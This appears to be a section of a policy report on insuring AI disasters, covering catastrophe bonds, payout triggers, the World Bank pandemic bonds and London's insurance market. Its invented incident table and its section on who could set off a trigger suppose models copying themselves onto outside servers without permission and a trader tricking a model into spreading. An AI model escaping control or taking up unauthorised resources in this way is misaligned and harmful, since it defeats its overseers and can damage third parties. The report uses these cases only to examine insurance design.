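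Trout does not discuss developers in other countries or those that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A government could require foreign companies to prove they had cover before selling access to their models, but it would have much less power over models people had already downloaded. Those copies would keep working if the developer lost its cover, and the insurer could neither monitor nor update them. The premium might be unaffordable if the developer remained liable for everything strangers did with the copies, but without that liability the insurer would have little reason to care how they were used. An expensive mandate might push some developers abroad or towards open release, though companies that make their money by selling access to a model would lose much of their revenue by giving it away.

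## Catastrophe bonds for AI disasters

A catastrophe bond raises capital from outside investors, such as pension funds and hedge funds, who agree to lose their money if a defined disaster happens. A developers' mutual, by contrast, would get most of its capital from its few members. Insurers mostly use catastrophe bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. The trade news site Artemis put the market at $65.6 billion at the end of June 2026 in its *Catastrophe bond ILS market report Q2 2026* (2026). No market has formed for bonds covering AI disasters, as Leung and colleagues note, but two writers have proposed one.

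### How the money moves

The company that wants cover, known as the sponsor, sets up a special-purpose company only to run the bond. Investors buy the bond, and the special-purpose company keeps their money as collateral in safe assets such as government debt. Each year investors receive a coupon, which consists of the interest on the collateral and a charge paid by the sponsor, called the risk spread. If a trigger event defined in the contract happens before the bond matures, the sponsor gets some or all of the collateral, and investors lose that much of their principal. Otherwise they get it all back.

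Suppose a hypothetical $500 million bond lasts three years and has a 2% chance each year of a trigger that uses up all the collateral. At a risk spread of 8%, the sponsor pays investors $40 million a year, while the expected loss is $10 million a year. If the collateral earns 4%, investors receive another $20 million a year. Over the three years, they have about a 6% chance of losing the $500 million. Otherwise, they collect every coupon and get all their principal back.

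The sponsor does not depend on an insurer's ability to pay, because the full payout is set aside in advance. But Trout and colleagues point out that locking up the full amount is expensive. A reinsurer covering twenty independent risks like this one would need about $1.5 billion to survive a one-in-200 year, while twenty bonds would tie up $10 billion. That disadvantage disappears if one faulty model could trigger all twenty, since the reinsurer would then need $10 billion too. Bonds may therefore compare better with reinsurance for AI than for storms.

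### Reti and Weil's proposal

In January 2026, Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil proposed in AI Frontiers that frontier developers sponsor catastrophe bonds without going through an insurer. Weil also wants courts to charge for uninsurable risks through punitive damages. Reti runs Exona Lab, a start-up that measures AI risk, according to AI Frontiers' *Daniel Reti*. His company might gain if investors needed such measurements.

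They think developers might buy cover voluntarily because lawsuits are already arriving and nobody knows how far courts will extend liability. They add that regulators could require a minimum amount of bond cover for a licence. A requirement looks more promising, because a firm that could never pay for a catastrophe has little reason to buy cover against one.

Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge tied to its score in a "Catastrophic Risk Index". An industry consortium or standards body would compile this independent safety rating from the work of evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers would have to publish risk measurements and admit outside auditors.

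To estimate the bonds' size, Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of the principal a year. They add four to six times that amount as a reward for investors, for a yearly cost of 10–14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. They regard this as a minimum, and think that legal mandates and growing confidence could raise the cover to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

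Reti and Weil's bonds would cost more than the 6–10% of the limit that insurers suggested to Trout for ordinary cover. At their prices, $10 million would buy a developer only about $70 million to $100 million of protection. Large developers could afford to spend far more, but investors might not be willing to buy enough bonds. A $50 billion bond, enough to reach the threshold for societal-scale losses, would be three quarters the size of the existing catastrophe bond market.

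The safety surcharge would also be a weak incentive at first. If the best-rated developer paid 10% and the worst paid 14%, the difference on a $100 million bond would be $4 million a year, too little to persuade any developer to adopt the $300 million precaution in the earlier examples. As with compulsory insurance, the threat of losing a licence would matter more than the discount.

### Court awards and measured events

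A trigger based on actual losses might require a court to award damages above some amount. The payment would match what the developer owed, but investors and victims could wait years for it. A "parametric" trigger depends on a measured event, such as a model gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission. It can pay within weeks, but the payment may not match the damage, a problem insurers call basis risk.

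A $500 million bond could pay out if courts award at least $500 million in damages, and another could pay out if a model runs without permission on more than 1,000 outside servers for a day.

| Invented incident | Court-award bond | Measured-event bond |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself to 1,200 idle servers and does $1 million of damage before staff delete it | Pays nothing | Pays $500 million |
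| A model working from 40 servers shuts down a power grid and does $3 billion of damage | Pays $500 million after a trial, if the developer is liable | Pays nothing |
| A model disables 5,000 hospital servers and does $2 billion of damage | Pays $500 million after a trial, if the developer is liable | Pays $500 million within weeks |

Leung and colleagues attribute the absence of AI catastrophe bonds to this problem. A provider's outage or withdrawal of a model might cause little insured loss, and the researchers found no measurement that investors accept as a trigger. On AI Frontiers' Substack page, a reader of Reti and Weil's article asked what it would mean for an AI to control resources if the account was in a person's name.

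Reti and Weil also consider a trigger based on total AI losses across the industry. This would avoid disputes about which company was responsible, though an auditor would still have to decide which losses AI had caused. For early bonds, they prefer a combined trigger, in which a detected technical failure would move the collateral into escrow and a court ruling would release it. This would protect the money from the start of the dispute, but victims would wait almost as long as under a court-award trigger.

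### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds to help the poorest countries respond to epidemics. There were two classes, both due to mature in July 2020 (World Bank, 2017). The $225 million of class A bonds paid 6.5% above a benchmark interest rate, and the $95 million of class B bonds, which covered more diseases and were riskier, paid 11.1% above it. Another $105 million of cover came through swaps, private contracts that work in a similar way. Rich donors paid the premiums.

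The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus payment. Twelve weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak. The World Bank's borrower countries had to have at least 250 deaths in total, with at least 20 in each of two or more countries. Cases in the borrower countries also had to be growing exponentially, with more than a fifth of them confirmed by laboratories.

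The conditions had already prevented a payment for Ebola. By December 2018, deaths in the Democratic Republic of Congo had passed the level for paying out 30% of the class B bonds, as Artemis reported. The bonds paid nothing because the disease had not spread far enough across borders. (The same facility had a separate cash fund, which gave $61.4 million to fight Ebola in Congo with no such formula.)

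COVID-19 met the conditions for a payout in April 2020. An earlier assessment, 122 days after the outbreak began, found that it had not met them, according to Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank's pandemic*. The insurance paid $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus, made up of all of class B and a sixth of class A. Bond investors lost $132.5 million, and the swap providers paid the rest. The investors' money was due to arrive on 15 May, according to ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020). The last of the 64 countries received its share by the end of September.

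Felix Stein, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, called the payouts "too expensive, too slow and too small". He was right about the size, since the average country got about $3 million. His claim about expense is more debatable, because the scheme paid out nearly twice the $107.2 million that donors paid in premiums. However, a worldwide pandemic is about the best case for a buyer of pandemic insurance.

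The scheme's most serious fault was its slowness. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020) quotes Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, as saying that the design "waits for people to die". In the scheme's defence, the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the trigger was met, though that figure depends on how many people those countries could test. The World Bank did not renew the insurance.

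GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* argues that one bad deal should not discredit the method, and points to more successful earthquake bonds for Mexico and Peru. Earthquakes suit measured triggers because instruments record their strength and location almost at once. An AI incident is more like an epidemic, in that somebody has to notice it and count the effects. Most of the evidence of an AI incident may also be in the developer's logs.

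### What investors charge for cyber disasters

Cyber catastrophe bonds are the closest existing product to a catastrophe bond for AI disasters. The amount outstanding grew from $785 million at the end of 2024 to $1.235 billion a year later, according to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. Trout and colleagues estimate that such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Artemis reports that one bond, sold privately in early 2026, covers cloud outages. Its record might offer some evidence of how investors would treat the failure of a widely used AI model.

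The rating agency AM Best compares the spread on each bond with its expected loss. The average property bond paid a spread of 2.97 times its expected loss in 2025. Cyber bonds from the insurer Beazley paid 10.5 to 11.3 times in 2024 and 5.1 to 8.5 times in 2026. AM Best thinks the fall may partly reflect investors' growing familiarity with cyber risk and partly how openly insurers explained their models and customers to investors.

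Reti and Weil propose paying investors five to seven times the expected loss, so they assume investors would price AI disaster risk about as they now price cyber risk. That seems optimistic for a first bond issue. At eleven times the expected loss, the cost would be 22% a year, and the five developers' $50 million would pay for only about $230 million of cover.

The cyber bond market is still not secure, despite lower prices. Two early sponsors, Axis Capital and Swiss Re, look unlikely to renew their bonds, according to analysts quoted by Artemis, and ordinary reinsurance has become cheaper. However, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (Evans, 2026) reports that Beazley was seeking at least another $200 million in November 2026.

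### Reading a probability from a price

The price investors accept for risking their own money on an AI disaster might indicate how likely they think it is, but that price also includes charges for uncertainty and illiquidity. Investors charge for uncertainty because the true probability may be far higher than the modelled one, and for illiquidity because they may not find a buyer for an unusual bond. In the invented example, reading the 8% spread as the chance of disaster would overstate the modelled risk by a factor of four.

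An observer would need to know what multiple investors were demanding to work out the probability. In the table, any trigger is assumed to use up the bond's entire principal.

| Multiple of expected loss | Where investors have accepted it | Yearly chance implied by an 8% spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | Average property bond, 2025 | 2.7% |
| 5.1 | Beazley's lowest, 2026 | 1.6% |
| 8.5 | Beazley's highest, 2026 | 0.9% |
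| 11.3 | Beazley's highest, 2024 | 0.7% |

Multiples also depend on the supply of capital. In the first half of 2026, average spreads on new catastrophe bonds fell by almost a percentage point from a year earlier, even though expected losses rose by 0.3 points. AM Best attributed the difference partly to abundant capital, according to Risk & Insurance's *CAT Bond Issuance Hits Record High As Reinsurance Capital Floods Market*. A fall in spreads therefore doesn't necessarily mean that risk has fallen.

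Differences between developers would be more informative. If two developers sold bonds with the same trigger on the same day, and investors demanded 8% from one and 12% from the other, they would presumably think the second more dangerous. Under Reti and Weil's plan, however, the index would set part of each coupon, so a gap between coupons might only reflect the ratings. Prices in later trading could add information if the bonds traded often enough. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes similar bonds for present-day AI systems, with yields that would adjust to each system's risk, so more dangerous developers would pay more.

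Reti and Weil suggest that unsold bonds would be a warning that AI is riskier than developers or regulators assumed, but investors might also stay away because they did not understand the trigger.

### Hidden faults and falling markets

A developer knows more about its models than investors do, which creates a risk of adverse selection. If investors believe the yearly chance of a trigger is 2%, but the developer's private tests suggest 10%, an 8% spread is a bargain for the developer.

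The audits and public index in Reti and Weil's plan are meant to close this gap. Trout and colleagues doubt that the market could close it alone, because someone still has to assess the risk before investors can price it. Beazley can show investors a large book of policies and years of claims, while a developer has a few models and no record of catastrophes. The developer may also replace those models several times before a three-year bond matures. Investors could demand a new audit for each release, but they are poorly placed to make the developer fix problems. An insurer can send engineers and threaten to cancel the policy, whereas an investor with a small share of a bond will probably sell it instead.

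Catastrophe bonds appeal to investors partly because hurricanes rarely move the stock market, but an AI disaster probably would. Trout and colleagues report that leading AI-related companies account for about three quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT launched. Pension funds bought 42% of the World Bank's class B bonds, and funds like these could lose money on an AI bond just as their shares fell, so they would want a higher coupon. The collateral should still be safe, which is an advantage over a promise from other developers whose own value had just collapsed.

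Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. Such a bet could cost more than the bond pays. If a disaster would halve the price of AI shares, an investor with $10 million in the bond needs a $20 million bet to recover the loss. In a year when those shares rise by 20%, the bet loses $4 million, while the bond's 8% spread brings in only $800,000.

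### Who could set off the trigger

People can cause an AI incident, unlike an earthquake, in order to collect on a bond. In the example of the 1,200 idle servers, the developer suffers $1 million of damage and collects $500 million, so it would have little reason to prevent such an escape and some reason to let it happen. The contract could limit the payment to the developer's actual losses, but that would bring back the delay. Or it could send the money to a fund for victims, as when the World Bank's donors paid for other countries' cover.

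Outsiders could also try to profit by causing a payout. A trader who could buy $50 million of protection on the same terms through a swap would pay $4 million a year, and might then trick a model into spreading to enough servers to trip the trigger. The contract could exclude deliberate acts, but investigators would have to find out who had prompted the model. Insider trading is another danger. Investors sold the pandemic bonds as COVID-19 spread, according to the Government Actuary's Department's *Pandemic bonds* (2021), and they were reacting largely to public news. If a model escaped, the developer's staff would probably know first and could tip off a fund before anyone else heard.

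Triggers based on court awards are harder to stage, but they affect the outcome of a lawsuit, because a developer whose bond will pay the damages has less reason to fight the claim or negotiate a low settlement. Investors would therefore want a say in the developer's defence, and would gain if the victims lost.

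## The case for a United Kingdom advantage

Insuring AI requires auditors to test the systems, underwriters to write the policies and investors to put up the capital. London has a good supply of all three, so one suggested national strategy is for Britain to become the place where companies from many countries have their AI risk assessed and insured. British insurers and auditors would then set the conditions for cover, which would give Britain an influence over AI safety that it lacks as a developer of AI.

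Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, but its parts are easy to find. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, wrote in the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) that Britain could lead the world in AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems work as intended. *Understanding AI Insurance and the role it plays in AI Assurance* (2025), from the trade body techUK, describes a loop in which good assurance lowers a company's insurance premium and insurers' demands lead companies to buy more assurance. Trout and colleagues list jobs for British insurance supervisors. The argument's last step, that a large London market would make AI safer in other countries, has the least support.

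Britain has used its insurance industry to put pressure on other countries before, with mixed results. Most of the world's large ships get their liability cover from a group of mutuals with strong links to London. From December 2022, Britain and its allies let their insurers cover tankers carrying Russian crude only if the oil had sold for no more than a set price. Russia responded by assembling a fleet of old tankers with obscure insurance, which shows that refusing cover works only when customers cannot buy it elsewhere.

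### Other people's capital

Lloyd's is a market, not an insurance company. By its own count, it includes more than 50 insurance companies, over 200 brokers and over 4,000 coverholders, firms authorised to write policies on the insurers' behalf. The capital belongs to syndicates, and several of them usually share a large or unusual risk, according to evidence published by the UK Parliament. A central body, the Corporation of Lloyd's, oversees the market.

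Suppose a coverholder that specialises in AI sells policies for $40 million in premiums, backed equally by five syndicates. It keeps 20%, or $8 million, and passes $32 million to the syndicates. If claims come to $60 million, the syndicates lose $28 million, or $5.6 million each. No syndicate has risked much on an unfamiliar product, and the coverholder has started an insurance business without an insurer's capital.

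It has also kept its $8 million after a terrible year. Syndicates can reduce this problem by paying part of the commission only if the policies make a profit, and they can withdraw the coverholder's authority. But a coverholder paid mainly by volume has some reason to be lenient with a careless customer.

Three AI specialists have used this route. Armilla AI (2026) says it went through Lloyd's Lab, the market's programme for new ventures, and in 2024 became the first coverholder devoted entirely to AI liability. AIUC and Testudo also have links to Lloyd's, according to Hindustan Times. Testudo is British, but Armilla and AIUC are North American firms that came to London for capital. This is good evidence that the market attracts such businesses, though they could also go elsewhere.

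Lloyd's also lets specialists divide a risk between them. Chaucer and Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* (2026) describes a pair of policies with separate limits. Chaucer's cyber policy pays if a hacker steals a company's records, while Armilla's pays if the company's chatbot gives a customer false advice without any break-in. When an incident involves both, rules agreed in advance divide the claim by type of harm. Chaucer can then price hacking without guessing how much AI liability its policy also covers.

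Whether any of this makes AI safer depends on what underwriters assess. Testudo planned to assess AI risk partly from data on lawsuits, Insurance Times reported. Lukasz Szpruch, a professor at Edinburgh and one of Trout's co-authors, told a techUK panel that underwriting from broad litigation trends was unlikely to encourage safer systems. He has a point, because a company that improves its own chatbot barely affects the number of lawsuits in its industry. Armilla, which was also on the panel, says it evaluates the customer's models and has turned down applicants whose controls were too immature. It often refers such companies to advisers who can help them qualify, according to Buckley's *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation* (2026). This is closer to the kind of underwriting that the case for a UK advantage depends on, but the only account of it comes from Armilla itself.

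Lloyd's is large, but an AI catastrophe could exceed its capital. Its members' funds stood at £31.1 billion (roughly $42 billion) at the end of 2025, according to Legal 500's *Connecting Capital And Insurance Risk* (2026). That is less than a single societal-scale loss of $50 billion, and the same money has to support cover for hurricanes, ships and everything else the market insures. Lloyd's can raise more through London Bridge 2, a company that takes on risk from syndicates and sells securities backed by it to outside investors, who have put in $2.9 billion so far. The structure could suit AI catastrophe bonds, but investors would still want a payout trigger they trusted.

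### Sixty-five ways for AI to cause a claim

The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the firms that manage syndicates, has drawn up 65 scenarios in which AI leads to an insurance claim. Examples include scanning software missing a patient's illness, an AI navigation system running a ship aground, and a smart thermostat ruining a painting. In 2025 the association asked its members how plausible each scenario was and how much of a typical policy's limit the loss might use up, but it received enough answers to report on only four of the scenarios.

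| Scenario | Plausibility (out of 5) | Size of loss (out of 5) | Combined score (out of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a professional firm's clients bad advice | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 |
| An AI malfunction shuts down a company's computers | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |
| A self-driving car injures its passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
| A product designed or made by AI has to be recalled | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |

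These are opinions from a small group. The survey drew 144 responses in all, and a scenario needed only six to be reported. The percentages for the computer shutdown are nearly all multiples of 12.5, so perhaps eight people answered that question. The size scores are relative to policy limits, so a loss scoring 5 could be $1 million or $100 million.

The list contains little about catastrophe. The association removed the scenarios in which many property or liability claims accumulate, along with one about a power grid failure and another about terrorists using AI to plan an attack. It kept one about a systemic failure of self-driving vehicles. No scenario involves a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. These choices may be sensible for a survey of people who sell individual kinds of policy, but they mean the survey doesn't address the main question about AI catastrophe.

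Trout and colleagues want the Council of Lloyd's, the market's governing body, to track exposure to advanced AI across all syndicates. They also want the Council or Britain's insurance regulator to commission models of AI catastrophes. This looks like one of the more useful things London could do. Syndicates already estimate their losses from a common set of hypothetical disasters, so Lloyd's could add the failure of a widely used AI model and see how much the whole market would owe.

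The survey also gives some evidence of how well London understands the risk. Trout and colleagues draw on it when they say that "nearly half" of underwriters trust their customers' AI risk management, but the underwriters were more confident than that. In the Lloyd's Market Association results, 45% of responses rated customers' precautions adequate in most cases, another 37% rated them adequate to reduce the risk of a severe loss, and only 18% rated them inadequate.

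The survey's results are only loosely comparable with the one in five businesses that report mature governance of agents. The survey covered all kinds of AI, including self-driving cars, and a company can avoid most losses without a mature system for agents. It is more worrying that many underwriters found the questions hard to answer. They said that insurers are far removed from their customers' use of AI and collect little information about it. If so, 82% of the answers expressed some confidence in precautions that the underwriters had mostly not seen.

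### Government testers and private auditors

Britain's AI Security Institute could help fill that gap. The government body tests advanced models, often before release, with the voluntary cooperation of their developers. It is also working with the National Physical Laboratory on a new AI Centre for Measurement, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). Insurers can use anything the Institute publishes, but no public arrangement seems to give them its confidential results.

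If insurers were given those results, a developer that expected a bad score to raise its premium might stop offering early access, and the Institute has no power to require it. It would also be unfair to show one insurer results that its rivals could not see. A public grade for each model would avoid that unfairness, though developers might still object.

Even full access would give underwriters only part of what they need to price a policy. The Institute can find out whether a model can hack a company or explain how to make a pathogen, but the price also depends on how a customer uses the model and how often people attempt such things. The Institute's results would probably be most useful for judging accumulation risk.

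Private auditors would have to do most of the work on individual customers. The British government estimates that the country's assurance industry has 524 companies, with about 12,500 employees (about 24 per company) and £1.01 billion of economic output in 2024. Relative to the size of the economy, the industry is larger than those in the United States, Germany or France. The government thinks its output could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if obstacles to AI adoption disappear, which would require growth of about 30% a year.

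The government also estimates that there are 161 "UK-based assurance firms", so the larger count may include many foreign ones, and it says that independent third-party auditors are a fairly small part of the industry. The industry's size also doesn't guarantee the quality of its work. The government found it hard to judge the quality of existing qualifications in AI assurance, and in September 2025 no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issued any of them. The government also quoted research suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

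UKAS has started accreditation work with a first group of firms that want to certify companies against ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, and twelve more firms have applied. The first group includes Schellman, which also audits companies for AIUC's certificate. But ISO 42001 covers how a company organises its use of AI, and an insurer mainly needs to know how often the system fails.

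In June 2026 a consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, started to build an assurance profession. In its first year it is to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills auditors need and a map of the information they need from clients. These are a reasonable start, but underwriters will not be able to get a failure rate from them. A separate government fund has £11 million for new ways of testing highly capable systems. That work is more relevant to catastrophes, though the fund is small compared with what the leading developers spend.

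Insurance might benefit auditors more than it has so far benefited from them. Companies often refuse to show auditors their data and models, but an insurer can make access a condition of cover. Szpruch warned that without rigorous standards, perhaps set through the insurance market, assurance would become "a box-ticking exercise" in which auditors compete on price. An insurer that has to pay for failures an auditor missed has a reason to care which auditor the customer hired. That reason is weak, though, if the insurer is competing for market share, as cyber insurers were when they settled for questionnaires.

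### Ending silent cover by decree

British supervisors have already dealt with silent cover once, for cyber losses. In 2017 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that checks whether insurers can pay claims, told them to identify cyber losses that ordinary policies might cover without saying so. In 2019 it asked for plans to reduce this exposure. From January 2020, Lloyd's phased in a requirement that policies state whether they cover cyber losses.

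Nearly all kinds of policy at Lloyd's must contain a cyber clause, according to the Lloyd's Market Association's *Understanding artificial intelligence risk in insurance products* (2025). The association's standard clauses apply to computer systems, a term that includes software and therefore AI, so they already determine whether some AI losses are covered. If an AI system at a waterworks adds the wrong chemicals, for example, the clause may exclude the loss, cover it up to a lower limit or cover it in full.

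Clear wording does not produce a sensible price, however. An insurer can expressly cover all computer failures and still charge the same premium to a firm that uses AI to draft emails and one whose AI controls a chemical plant. The wording has not stayed clear either. In 2026 a Lloyd's official warned that it was not always obvious whether underwriters meant their cyber policies to cover liability claims, according to Reinsurance News' *Lloyd's warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors*. She preferred insurers to fix this themselves and acknowledged that Lloyd's had a mixed record of dictating wording.

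Trout and colleagues want the PRA or the Council of Lloyd's to encourage or order insurers to end silent AI cover by a set date. Either could probably do it faster than the many state regulators who oversee American insurers. But an underwriter facing a deadline may find it easier to exclude AI than to learn to price it. Lloyd's bulletins of 2022 and 2024 on state-backed cyberattacks led to widespread exclusions, as Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) notes. A deadline for AI would therefore work best in parts of the market where customers could already buy specialist cover. It would also need a willing regulator, but MPs on the Commons Treasury Committee have criticised Britain's financial regulators for being too passive about AI.

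### A British backstop for cyber and AI

Syndicates would still need someone else to cover the largest losses. Pool Re, the state-backed terrorism reinsurer, covers physical damage from a terrorist cyberattack but not ordinary ransomware or a faulty software update. In 2025, after several expensive attacks on British companies, Pool Re, brokers and MPs were among those who proposed a wider state scheme for cyber risk.

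The government's best-known response to that year's attacks came after hackers stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, when it guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to protect the company and its suppliers. The guarantee was quicker to arrange than a reinsurance scheme, and the loan has to be repaid. But other large companies may now expect similar help, and the government had collected no premiums and set no security conditions before the attack. A standing scheme could do both, though it would start with small reserves.

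A British scheme for AI would face a further difficulty, because the company at fault would probably be foreign. Suppose an American developer's model causes £10 billion of damage to British businesses. If the scheme worked like Pool Re, British policyholders would have paid the premiums, and British taxpayers would cover any losses the pool could not. The victims would be paid quickly, but the developer would have had no reason to be more careful unless the scheme could sue it to recover the money. Charging the developer directly would give it one, but Parliament would have to make the charge a condition of doing business in Britain.

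### American developers and American courts

The same difficulty affects private insurance. Most of the leading AI developers are American, and so are many of the businesses that use their models. A study by the Geneva Association found that demand for AI cover was highest among companies in the United States and China, with intermediate demand in Britain. London could still sell the policies, since Lloyd's has insured against American hurricanes and earthquakes for more than a century.

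If London underwriters insured American AI developers, American judges and legislators would decide much of what the policies had to pay. Lloyd's lost about £8 billion on business from 1988 to 1992, largely because American courts held companies liable for asbestos and pollution under policies that London underwriters had sold decades earlier. The losses ruined many of the individuals who had put up the capital. Underwriters who insured American developers would again have to forecast the decisions of courts that Britain cannot influence.

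British law adds little leverage over AI developers. The government promised legislation on the most powerful AI systems, but Britain has no such statute, so no developer has to buy insurance, admit an auditor or report a near miss as a condition of operating there. California, New York and the European Union have all gone further. The techUK panel expected insurers to treat compliance with the EU's AI Act as a minimum for covering high-risk systems, which would mean London insurers were enforcing EU standards.

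Capital and talent can also leave. A coverholder that finds Lloyd's too cautious can take its tests and customers to Munich Re or an American insurer. Lloyd's chief executive, Patrick Tiernan, has said that the market "lost our entrepreneurial zeal" while urging underwriters to take more chances on new business such as data centres, according to Insurance Day. Taking more chances would help London win customers, but it could also make underwriters less willing to refuse risky ones.

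### Premiums for London and safety for everybody else

Suppose AI insurance grew to $10 billion in premiums a year and London sold 30% of it. If brokers and coverholders kept a fifth of London's premiums, they would earn $600 million a year. They could earn this even if insurers based prices only on a customer's revenue and industry, which would not reward precautions. Schwarcz and Wolff argued in Lawfare that such crude measures may be enough to keep insurers solvent.

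British work can also make AI slightly safer without earning London's insurance market anything. The AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for testing models. An American insurer could use it to identify dangerous agents and refuse to cover them until their owners fixed them.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would prove little |
|---|---|---|
| London gains commercially | A rising share of the world's AI premiums; specialists that stay when offered capital elsewhere | More product launches or more assurance firms |
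| Ordinary AI failures become rarer | Fewer serious incidents at insured firms than at similar uninsured ones; test scores that predict claims | Low loss ratios or a growing number of certificates |
| Catastrophes become less likely | Developers that improve containment or delay a release because an insurer required it | Several years without a catastrophe |

The arrival of Armilla and AIUC is already some evidence for the commercial claim. There is little evidence on ordinary failures beyond Armilla's account of the customers it turned away, and there seems to be none on catastrophes. Policies with limits of $25 million or $50 million are unlikely to produce any, because losing such a policy would barely affect a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

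The PRA could help answer the question about ordinary failures if it decided to end silent AI cover. It could set an early date for some types of policy and a later date for others, as Lloyd's did for cyber, and require insurers to report AI claims in the same form throughout. Researchers could then see whether companies whose premiums began to depend on their AI safeguards had fewer incidents than companies still waiting for the change. They would also have to count incidents at companies that lost their cover, or widespread exclusions would look like an improvement in safety.
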